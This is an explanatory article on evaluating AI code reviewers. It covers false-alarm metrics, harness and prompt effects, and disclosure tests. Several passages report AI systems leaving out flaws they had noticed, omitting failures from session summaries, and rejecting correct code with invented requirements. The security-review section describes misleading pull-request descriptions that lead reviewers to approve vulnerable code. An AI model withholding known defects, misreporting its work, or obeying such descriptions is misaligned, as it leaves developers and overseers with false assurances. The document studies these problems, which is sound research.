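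Counting individual comments creates a different problem, because a false-alarm rate depends on how many times the reviewer could have raised a false alarm and didn't, and an open-ended review has no such number. A 400-line diff does not offer 400 occasions, since a comment can concern one character, a whole function, or a missing check. Radiologists face the same problem when they search a scan for tumours. *Empirical plots from FROC data*, a textbook chapter on their methods, rejects dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion to get the number of places a radiologist could have marked.

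Radiology's answer is free-response ROC analysis, or FROC. The reader marks every suspicious spot on a scan and rates how confident they are in each mark. According to *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, from the same textbook, the term "free-response" goes back to a 1961 experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone, without knowing how many tones to expect. The FROC curve then plots two quantities as the confidence threshold varies:

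Lesion localisation fraction = correct marks at or above the threshold ÷ all lesions

Non-lesion localisation fraction = wrong marks at or above the threshold ÷ all scans

The method also works for code, with defects replacing lesions, comments replacing marks, and pull requests replacing scans. It doesn't require counting true negatives, because the second quantity is the number of wrong comments per pull request. Suppose a model reviews 100 pull requests with 150 listed defects and rates its confidence in each comment from 1 to 4.

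| Comments counted | Correct | Wrong | Share of defects found | Wrong comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 | 45 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rated 3 or 4 | 75 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rated 2 to 4 | 90 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All | 96 | 200 | 0.64 | 2.00 |

If a newer model posts 75 correct and 30 wrong comments, it reports fewer defects than the old model's 96, but its result lies exactly on the old model's curve, so it has probably just become more selective. If it posts 75 correct and 80 wrong comments, it is worse, because the old model reported 90 defects with the same number of wrong comments.

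The area under the curve is an awkward score because the number of wrong comments per pull request has no upper limit. A common alternative takes only the most confident wrong mark on each scan and plots the share of scans on which this mark reaches the threshold, which cannot exceed 1. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of readers looking for disease outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, used the area under this alternative curve as its main score.

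FROC still depends on a complete list of defects and on a sound rule for matching comments to them. The curve also ends at the last comment the model made, so it can't show whether the model missed the other 54 defects in the table or noticed them but didn't report them.

### Overcorrection: flagging code that works

Zheng and colleagues called two of the models on MCR-Bench conservative, but the benchmark has no defect-free code, so there is no false-alarm rate to confirm this. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used both a correct and a buggy version of each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each model read the task description and one version of the code, then judged, without running the code, whether it did what the description required.

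Jin and Chen compared three prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In the second, they also asked for a short explanation. In the full prompt, they asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code. The figures below are the percentages of correct programs that the models rejected on the two larger collections. Jin and Chen call this the false negative rate because they treat "correct" as the positive answer, but it is the false-alarm rate in the sense used here.

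| Model | HumanEval: direct | explain | full | MBPP: direct | explain | full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

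Even the direct prompt produced many false alarms, and every model raised more with the full prompt. Asking for an explanation alone sharply increased false alarms for GPT-4o and Llama but reduced them for Mistral on all three collections. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the best reviewers of late 2026.

The full prompt seems to have changed mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5's threshold for flagging a defect. The published rates for MBPP give a d′ of 1.29 with either prompt, while c falls from −0.86 to −0.96. On QuixBugs, d′ goes from 1.90 to 1.96 and c from −0.70 to −0.98. Llama, by contrast, flagged 72.5% of the buggy QuixBugs programs and 52.5% of the correct ones with the direct prompt, and 70% and 77.5% with the full prompt. The longer prompt apparently made Llama worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones, though QuixBugs has only 40 pairs.

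GPT-4o's shift is the largest but is harder to analyse. On HumanEval it rejected 43 correct programs with the direct prompt and 120 with the full one, while its missed bugs fell from four to zero. Its threshold for reporting a defect clearly dropped. With the correction for extreme rates, d′ also falls, from 2.6 to 2.1, but a single missed bug would have changed the second figure by about 0.4. The buggy programs were too easy to show whether GPT-4o's ability had changed.

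The full prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so a model that answered in that order gave its "no" before writing any explanation. Writing the explanation therefore could not have helped it find the fault. The request for an explanation may itself have led the models to report more faults, perhaps because detailed instructions for the case of a "no" make that answer seem expected.

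Few of the false alarms were complaints about style. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% claimed a logic error, 14.1% cited an invented requirement, 13.2% claimed a boundary error (such as "less than" instead of "at most"), and 11.7% relied on a misreading of the description. A developer would have to check each of these claims before dismissing it.

Jin and Chen also asked whether models that correctly rejected buggy code gave the right reason. With GPT-4o as the judge, the explanations named the right type of bug 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. This probably understates how often the models found the bug. In the paper's example of a mismatch, a loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition but described the bug as missing logic, whereas it was labelled a misused value. Still, a correct verdict alone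 is weak evidence that a model found the defect, especially if the model also rejects most correct code.

### Flaws that models recognise but don't mention

The idea that a model may detect more flaws than it reports predates today's code-reviewing models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise answers, mainly summaries of texts, and compared three abilities. Generation is the average quality of the model's answers. For discrimination, the model writes several answers and rates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and the answer rated least likely is kept. For critique, the model writes a criticism of each answer, and the answer with the least severe criticism is kept.

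If discrimination selects better answers than critique does, the model's ratings must reflect flaws that its written criticisms leave out. Saunders and colleagues found signs of such a gap, which suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they didn't put into words. But the size of the gap depends on how you measure it. In their setup, a human checked whether each criticism was valid, and discrimination had no such help. On simple tasks, critique even did better than discrimination.

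Even so, people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people without help, according to the account in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI later applied the approach to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers. Part of the method is a search with an adjustable reporting threshold. CriticGPT writes 28 critiques of the same code, each of which highlights passages and says what is wrong with them. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique, gives each one a score. The search then picks the critique with the highest total:

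total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a score of 1.4 and five highlights. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the long one wins. A higher modifier therefore catches more bugs but also reports more false ones. OpenAI tried four settings and by default used the one that gave about four highlights per critique. Besides moving the threshold for reporting, the search can improve the critique itself, because it chooses the best of 28 attempts.

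Later researchers have paid more attention to whether a critic finds the actual flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI-assisted checking measured only whether the judge reached the right verdict. Their five datasets, one on coding, contain long solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors, so a critic that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason gets no credit. On some of the tasks, human experts still did better than the best model tested.

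### Probing the threshold directly

The simplest way to look for defects that a model has noticed but not reported is to ask for every finding, with a severity and a confidence for each, and filter the list afterwards. The tester can apply the same cut-off to every run and use the ratings to plot a FROC curve. Comparisons between models should use the curves rather than a shared cut-off, because a confidence of 80% may mean different things from different models. Asking for every finding can also lead a model to invent some. If the longer list contains more real defects but also many more wrong ones, the increase may come more from guessing than from defects the model had previously held back.

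The tester can also compare an open-ended review with a direct question. In the online shop whose page crashes when a product has no ratings, the tester first asks for a review. If the model doesn't mention the crash, the tester asks in a fresh conversation whether the code handles products without ratings correctly. A "no" suggests that the model can recognise the defect, but the question also reveals where to look, and Jin and Chen found that some models readily reject correct code. The tester should therefore ask the same question about a corrected version, because a "no" to both versions is not evidence that the model recognised the defect.

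A forced choice removes the threshold. The model sees the defective and the corrected version and must say which one has the defect, so reluctance to flag doesn't affect its score. If the theory's assumptions hold, the share of right answers depends only on d′. In the worked example, the old model should be right about 83% of the time, B 84% and C 71%. In *Represented but misread*, the models' answers often depended on the order of the options, so each pair should appear in both orders. Comparing two versions is also easier than reviewing one, because the difference between them shows where the defect is.

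The most direct evidence comes from the reasoning that a model writes before its review. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) describes an example from tests at Greptile. In its reasoning, GPT 5.5 identified a deadlock, in which two operations each wait forever for the other, and listed it as one of two key issues. Its final review included the other issue but not the deadlock. When Caridad gave the model extra guidance to be thorough, it posted both.

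Caridad also observed that reviews by Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, averaged about one or two comments in early testing, while those by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged seven or eight. GPT 5.5's recall was very low at first, but recovered when it was asked for seven to ten comments. This is consistent with the model having withheld defects, which Caridad partly attributes to the instructions in OpenAI's review tool. But the post doesn't include the recall before the change or the false alarms after it. The comment counts also exaggerate the difference in how many defects the models flagged, because Opus's comments included praise, style suggestions and questions about intent. These observations come from a vendor, Greptile, which has built a feature on the post's main finding that each model misses more bugs in its own code.

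Developers often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a defect missing from the summary may still have influenced the review. A passing mention is also weak evidence, since a careful reviewer considers many suspicions and rightly drops most of them. Testers can check for this by also counting the suspicions raised about sound code. Suppose model B identifies the real defect in its reasoning for 85 of 100 defective samples and raises a nonexistent one for 40 of 100 sound samples, while its final reviews flag 60 and 12. The final reviews omit 25 real defects and 28 false alarms, and their d′ is slightly higher (1.43) than that of the reasoning (1.29). If the model had dropped false alarms at the same rate as real defects, about 28 false alarms would have remained and d′ would have fallen to 0.84.

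## How instructions, context and software around the model change what it flags

A team can change what a model flags without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). It can reword the review prompt, supply another repository, reduce the amount of reasoning, or move the model to a different tool. Some of these changes shift the model's threshold for reporting a defect, and others affect which defects it can find.

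### Newer models may take instructions more literally

Many review prompts contain phrases such as "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick", presumably because an earlier model commented too much. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, warns that such a prompt can lower recall after an upgrade. According to the guide, Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as earlier models and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below the stated bar. Earlier models followed the instruction less strictly and reported some of these bugs anyway. The guide calls the lower recall "likely a harness effect, not a capability regression", and adds that precision typically rises.

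Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model "might" take a conservative instruction literally and report less. An Anthropic guide that covers Opus 4.8 makes the same point, also hedged, and credits that model with higher recall and precision in internal tests, but gives no figures for either claim. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) advises developers to adjust their prompts and harnesses, but doesn't mention a drop in recall.

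Anthropic recommends asking the model for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step. If the model has to filter during the review, the prompt should define concretely which bugs to report, for example any that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failing test or a misleading result. This rule clearly covers the online shop's division by zero, which a model might reasonably leave out of a list of "high-severity" issues.

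Flores and Vijay (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on 100 open-source pull requests for the vendor CodeRabbit and compared it with the mix of models in the company's product. Opus 4.8 produced fewer critical findings (29 against 35) and fewer major ones (81 against 119), but roughly twice as many minor findings and twice as many nitpicks. Flores and Vijay offer as a "working explanation" that Opus 4.8 follows conservative prompts literally. The results don't fit this well, because if literal obedience to an order to report only serious issues lowered recall, the model should mostly have missed minor defects and still flagged serious ones.

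Opus 4.8 may instead have found the problems but rated them as less serious. On 61% of the pull requests, its actionable comments covered what a senior human reviewer would have flagged, against 62% for the product's usual models. For the system's full output, the figures were 72% and 68%. With 100 pull requests, differences this small could easily be chance. So could the fall from 35 to 29 critical findings, which is less than one standard error. The comparison is also weak evidence about the upgrade, because the baseline was a mix of models and not Opus 4.7.

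CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) describes a similar test on about 100 known issues, with three runs of each setup. At its second-highest effort level, Opus 5 caught 55.2% of the issues in actionable comments, compared with 61.1% for the product's usual models. The precision of those comments was 39.3% for Opus 5 and 35.2% for the usual models. A higher reporting threshold would produce this combination of lower recall and higher precision. However, Opus 5 produced about four times as many nitpicks as the usual models, and its precision across all comments was lower, at 28.6% compared with 32.8%. CodeRabbit scored the comments after its own software had filtered them, so some of the misses may be defects that Opus 5 reported and the filter removed.

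Literal obedience to the prompt is a plausible cause of lower recall in new Claude models, but the size of its effect is unknown. CodeRabbit advises developers to compare a restrictive prompt with a broad one, which would test this explanation directly, but its post contains no such comparison. The closest evidence comes from another company's model, GPT 5.5. Caridad observed that its recall recovered when the prompt asked for seven to ten comments.

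### A description that calls the code secure

A pull request's description may include the author's opinion that the code is safe. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an opinion affects a model's verdict.

Mitropoulos and colleagues took 247 files with a publicly recorded vulnerability and 250 files in which the developers had fixed one. The files were in C, PHP and JavaScript, with a median length of 707 lines, and the median fix changed only five lines. Four models from 2024 judged each file under five versions of the prompt, all with the same task and answer format. One version was neutral, two suggested that the file was vulnerable, one weakly and one strongly, and the other two suggested in the same way that it was secure. The researchers then checked by hand whether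 each flag on a vulnerable file described the recorded vulnerability.

The table shows how many of the 247 vulnerable files each model flagged, and in how many it identified the right vulnerability. The second set of figures is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Flagged, neutral prompt | Flagged, told the file is secure | Right vulnerability, neutral prompt | Right vulnerability, told the file is secure |
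|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 240 | 9 | 77 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 169 | 21 | 49 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 236 | 196 | 100 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 239 | 133 | 81 | 72 |

The strong claim of security reduced the reported detection rate by 16 to 94 percentage points. This exaggerates the loss of ability, because the models could barely distinguish vulnerable files from fixed ones even with the neutral prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the fixed ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.06. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both, for a d′ of zero. Some flags on the fixed files may be correct, since those files may contain other vulnerabilities, but most of the flags on vulnerable files were also about something other than the recorded flaw.

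The hand-checked figures are more informative and differ sharply between models. GPT-4o-mini's correct identifications fell from 77 to 8, which is a serious failure. DeepSeek V3 lost 9 correct identifications but also 97 incorrect ones, so for this model the claim that the code was secure worked much like a request to be more selective. The paper marks the losses for DeepSeek and Gemini as highly significant under a test that treats the two conditions as separate samples, but DeepSeek's loss of nine files out of 247 is less than one standard error on that test.

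Mitropoulos and colleagues also conclude that a false claim of security does more harm than a false warning. The warning raised the false alarm rate by only 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points for three of the models, but those models were already flagging over 90% of the fixed files, so the rate had little room to rise. Haiku's rate had more room, and a strong warning raised it by 13.6 points. A strong claim of security lowered Haiku's detection rate by 59.9 points, so the asymmetry is probably real, at least for Haiku. Oddly, a weak hint that the code might be vulnerable lowered Haiku's false alarm rate from 68.4% to 43.2%.

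When told the code was secure, all four models missed the same 34 vulnerabilities. Most involved a small missing check, such as "greater than" where the code needed "at least". Mitropoulos and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, on pull requests that each undid the fix for one of these vulnerabilities and were described as security improvements. Copilot failed in 35% of cases, recommending that six be accepted and giving unclear advice on another six.

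When Mitropoulos and colleagues told Copilot to ignore the description and look only at the code, it identified the vulnerability in all 12 of these cases. Since they repeated only the failures, some of the improvement could have come from asking again. But if the failures had been random, a second attempt would have succeeded about 65% of the time, and 12 successes in a row would happen only about once in 200 tries, so the description was very likely a cause of the failures. Whether the instruction is a good remedy is less clear, because every pull request in this test was defective and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

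Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did worse in a separate test, which used 17 known vulnerabilities from ten open-source projects and the projects' own review prompts. The misleading descriptions succeeded in 88% of cases. This test was harder because a simulated attacker could revise the description up to three times after seeing the review. Removing the description, and adding an instruction to ignore the author's other comments if necessary, restored detection in 94% of cases. But removing the description also makes ordinary bugs harder to find, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the author intended can't easily tell whether the code does it.

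### Product changes that looked like a worse model

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. None of the changes affected the API, which developers use to call the model directly, so a test through the API would have found no decline.

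On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before answering. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the new default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

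The next change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. To reduce costs, Anthropic meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn of that session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude's context still included its earlier actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

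On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. One of many evaluations is likely to show a small drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

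The problems were hard to diagnose because each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid the caching bug in most of their sessions. The company took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

The complaints were about coding in general, and Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected reviews. But each change could plausibly make a model flag fewer defects. A model that does less reasoning may miss a connection between two files. If its earlier reasoning is lost, it may not check a possible defect it had identified. If its answer is limited to 100 words, it may leave some defects out.

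The caching bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later reran its review tool on the pull requests that had caused it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the repositories it needed for complete context, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company has since begun letting its review tool read additional repositories.

This is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is a better reviewer, because it concerns one bug and Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model. The choice of bug also favours the newer model, because the bug had escaped an automated review before Opus 4.7 came out. The post doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the context. Anthropic's decision to supply more repositories suggests that it thought the context was important.

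### Reasoning effort and code review

When Flores and Vijay reduced Opus 4.8's reasoning in CodeRabbit's tests, precision fell by four points and the share of pull requests with the right actionable comments fell by five. These differences are small for a sample of 100 pull requests, but they are consistent with Anthropic's advice that effort matters more for Opus 4.8 than for any earlier Opus model. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.8 follows instructions most literally at low effort, so a low setting could strengthen the effect of a conservative prompt.

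Anthropic claims that Opus 5's reviews remain accurate at lower effort. CodeRabbit's results partly support this. Medium effort caught the most known issues when CodeRabbit counted every comment, with a precision of 26.4%, against 28.6% at the second-highest level. CodeRabbit used a "junior reviewer" profile at medium effort and a "senior reviewer" profile at the higher levels, so either the profile or the effort could explain the difference.

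Default settings can mislead users who compare models. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort by default. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a higher effort level and made it the default for everyone who had not chosen a setting. It added the word limit to the system prompt on the same day. A user on default settings who compared Opus 4.6 on 15 April with Opus 4.7 on 16 April was therefore also comparing different effort levels and system prompts.

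### The same reviewer model in different harnesses

*OpenCodeReview* compares whole harnesses. Its own harness, also called OpenCodeReview, uses fixed rules to choose the files and give each a checklist. A separate agent then reviews each file and can look up other code with a small set of search and reading tools. Finally, the model is given only the diff and the comments, and deletes any comment that the diff contradicts. Claude Code and Codex instead use general-purpose agents that choose what to read.

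On AACR-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score (SEM-F1 in the paper) of 25.10% in OpenCodeReview and 11.57% in Claude Code. The table breaks down these and two other results, in percent.

| Model | Harness | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 20.0 | 33.9 | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 28.9 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | about 13 | about 16 | about 14 |
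| GPT-5.5 | Codex | about 5 | about 28 | 8.4 |

Opus 4.6 flagged more of the known issues in Claude Code than in OpenCodeReview, though its F1 was lower in Claude Code. It posted 4,580 comments there, about 23 per pull request, and most matched no known issue. The six models in OpenCodeReview posted between 465 and 1,096 comments each. GPT-5.5, by contrast, had a recall of only about 5% in Codex, while every model in OpenCodeReview reached at least about 12%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how many comments each harness lets through.

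The results also show that a harness can exaggerate the difference between an old model and a new one. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 had recall about 16 points lower than Opus 4.6 and more than twice the precision. A tester who used only Claude Code might conclude that the newer model was much worse at finding defects. In OpenCodeReview, the recall gap was at most about 8 points, since Opus 4.6 had 20% recall and no model scored below about 12%. The pattern in Claude Code matches what Anthropic describes for conservative prompts, but this experiment did not vary the instructions, so it cannot identify the cause.

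There are good reasons to doubt the exact ratio of 2.17 between the two F1 scores. Most of the people behind *OpenCodeReview* work at Alibaba or Nanjing University and were testing their own tool, and five of them had also helped build AACR-Bench. AACR-Bench's incomplete list also penalizes a harness that posts many comments. The paper attributes the higher precision to the final deletion step but presents no results without that step.

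### A larger gap on puzzle games

An even larger harness effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that OpenAI's 2026 flagship model had a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The games don't involve code review, but the cause of the gap is unusually well documented.

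The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long. ARC Prize ran both at every effort level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
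| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort level, the two harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, so its effect measured in one harness does not apply to the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.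 OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with GPT-6 Astra support the explanation.

The caching bug in Claude Code caused a similar loss of reasoning, leaving the model with a record of its actions but not of the thinking behind them. A model reviewing code could have the same problem if it suspects a defect in one file and its harness discards that reasoning before the model opens the next.

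Some news reports made a misleading comparison between models by using scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Its improvement over Sol was real, but the change of harness accounted for about 40% of the apparent gain.

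### When the harness makes little difference

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found no clear harness effect in a comparison from February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally runs models in simple harnesses of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and continues. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Critics suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, harnesses that their developers had optimised for their own models.

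METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

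METR looked for problems that could have hidden an advantage. It gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and the preliminary result barely changed. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. A few odd behaviours remained, such as GPT-5 in Codex often ending with an offer of further help when there was no user.

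Any difference between the harnesses was too small or too variable for this test to establish, which doesn't show that they are equally good. METR concludes only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference. It had also matched each model with the simple harness that seemed to suit it better in preliminary tests, so a less suitable simple harness might have performed worse than the specialised one.

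The most likely reason for the small effect is that METR's harnesses all gave the models what they needed to make progress. An agent that can act, see the result and try again can make up for a clumsy prompt or an awkward tool. In ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, the model could also see the results of its moves, but it lost the reasoning that would have helped it learn from them. ARC-AGI-3 also scores models on how few actions they need, so wasted moves lower the score even when the model eventually solves the game.

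An agent that writes a program can run it and see it fail, but a reviewer that overlooks a defect such as a division by zero usually gets no signal that it has missed anything. A reviewer's score also depends directly on how many comments it posts, which a harness can change with an instruction or a filter. METR's result is therefore little reassurance that two review tools with the same model will flag the same defects.

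Even within one harness, the size of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Yet two sentences about length had caused the 3% drop in April. The evaluations may have missed a loss from the larger edit, since the April instruction had also passed Anthropic's tests until the company tried a broader set.

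## Tests of whether a model mentions flaws it was not asked about

Disclosure tests measure how often a model brings up a flaw when the user has asked for something else. The tester plants a flaw in code, data or a record of earlier work, requests an ordinary task involving that material, and checks whether the model mentions the flaw. Anthropic describes several such tests in its system cards, the reports on tests, capabilities and risks that it publishes with new models. It ran them on its own Claude models, so the results don't show how models from OpenAI or Google would behave.

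### A planted fault in a data analysis

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a flawed-analysis test in which the user wants a number from a small dataset with a few broken data points. The model either gets existing analysis code or has to write its own. The existing code handles the broken points badly, for example by turning a failed measurement into a zero.

Suppose five customers of the online shop rated a kettle. Four gave it 5, 4, 5 and 4, and the fifth rating failed to save. Code that counts the missing rating as zero gives an average of 3.6, while leaving it out gives 4.5. A model that reports 3.6 misinforms the user. If it works around the fault without saying so and reports 4.5, the number is right, but the user doesn't learn that the code is unreliable. To flag the defect, the model has to mention the missing rating or how the code treats it.

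For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic checked whether the model noticed the unreasonable logic and fixed it before reporting the number. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model with a perfect score, meaning it never reported a false number. When models failed, they had usually noticed the questionable logic but reported the result anyway, and Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. A perfect score doesn't quite prove perfect disclosure, because a model can also avoid a false number by fixing the logic without mentioning it.

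In the card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, Anthropic puts more weight on disclosure and describes the test as checking whether the model proactively flags mistakes. Opus 5 identified the problem in every case, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, a model from a separate and more powerful line. The test is therefore saturated and can't show which of the three is the most forthcoming.

A perfect score doesn't rule out rare lapses. A model that passed all of 100 trials could still fail in up to about 3% of cases, and Anthropic's description of the test doesn't give the number of trials. Every dataset in the test, or the code that processes it, also has a flaw, so a model that raised suspicions about all data, sound or not, would lose no points.

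### Summarising a session that went wrong

The code-summary test examines how a model reports on its own work. Anthropic gives the model the record of a coding session that didn't fully succeed, as the conversation so far. The code may still fail some tests, a requested feature may be missing, or the AI may have made a design decision without the user's approval. Anthropic then adds a message in which the user asks for a status report or a pull request description. Some versions are neutral and others open with praise for a job well done, but the user never asks whether anything went wrong. The model fails if its summary leaves out the important events.

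Because the session is supplied ready-made, the score reflects how the model reports failures, not how often it causes them. Asking for a summary also keeps the model from going back to complete the work. The drawback is that the model has to own up to mistakes in a session it didn't produce, and Anthropic concedes that the sessions are shorter than many of those in which it sees the problem in practice.

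Opus 4.8 failed to raise the important events in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview, an earlier but generally more capable model. Anthropic plots 95% confidence intervals but does not state their values. If the test had 300 sessions per model, the intervals would be roughly 2% to 6% for Opus 4.8 and 23% to 33% for Mythos Preview, and chance could not explain the gap. The ratio between the two rates would be much less certain, with an interval of about 4 to 14.

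All the sessions contain failures, so the test cannot measure a model's false-alarm rate. A model that also invented problems in successful sessions would score as well as one that did not. Anthropic could check for this by adding sessions without failures.

### Where "around four times" comes from

Anthropic didn't name the test behind its claim that Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The most likely source is the code-summary test. Anthropic describes the fall from Mythos Preview's rate in that test as fivefold and the fall from Opus 4.7's as almost as large, which fits a factor of about four. Opus 4.8 made no errors in the flawed-analysis test or in a test of tracing values through code, so neither can give a ratio of four. A test of overconfidence about unfamiliar commands showed a more than tenfold improvement over Opus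 4.7, which is too large to match the claim.

The published numbers don't quite agree. A fall from 27.6% to 3.7% is a factor of 7.5, not 5. Opus 4.7's rate was about 15% if it was four times 3.7%, but well above 20% if it was nearly 7.5 times 3.7%. The improvement matters to users either way. Out of 100 summaries of failed sessions, Opus 4.7 would have left out something important in roughly 15 to 25, and Opus 4.8 in about 4.

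Anthropic's claim is also loosely worded if this test is its source. Anthropic was referring to flaws in code that the model had written. In the code-summary test, the model didn't write the code, and the failures include missing features and unapproved design decisions, which aren't necessarily flaws in the code. The evidence supports a slightly different claim, that Opus 4.8 is several times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave important failures out of a summary of a coding session.

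### What shows that the model noticed?

Anthropic argues that as Claude becomes more capable, what would once have counted as failures of ability are "often better considered alignment failures", meaning failures to act as users and developers intend. If an early version of Claude didn't mention a crucial fact, it had probably not noticed it. A recent version is more likely to have noticed and said nothing, perhaps because it was focused narrowly on its task or because adjusting to the new information would have been inconvenient. Making such a model better at finding problems would do little to help the user, because it doesn't report the ones it already finds.

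A capable model that doesn't mention a defect may have missed it, so the argument requires evidence that the model noticed the defect. General ability is weak evidence of that. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems flagged only about a third of the known bugs, even though their task was to look for bugs.

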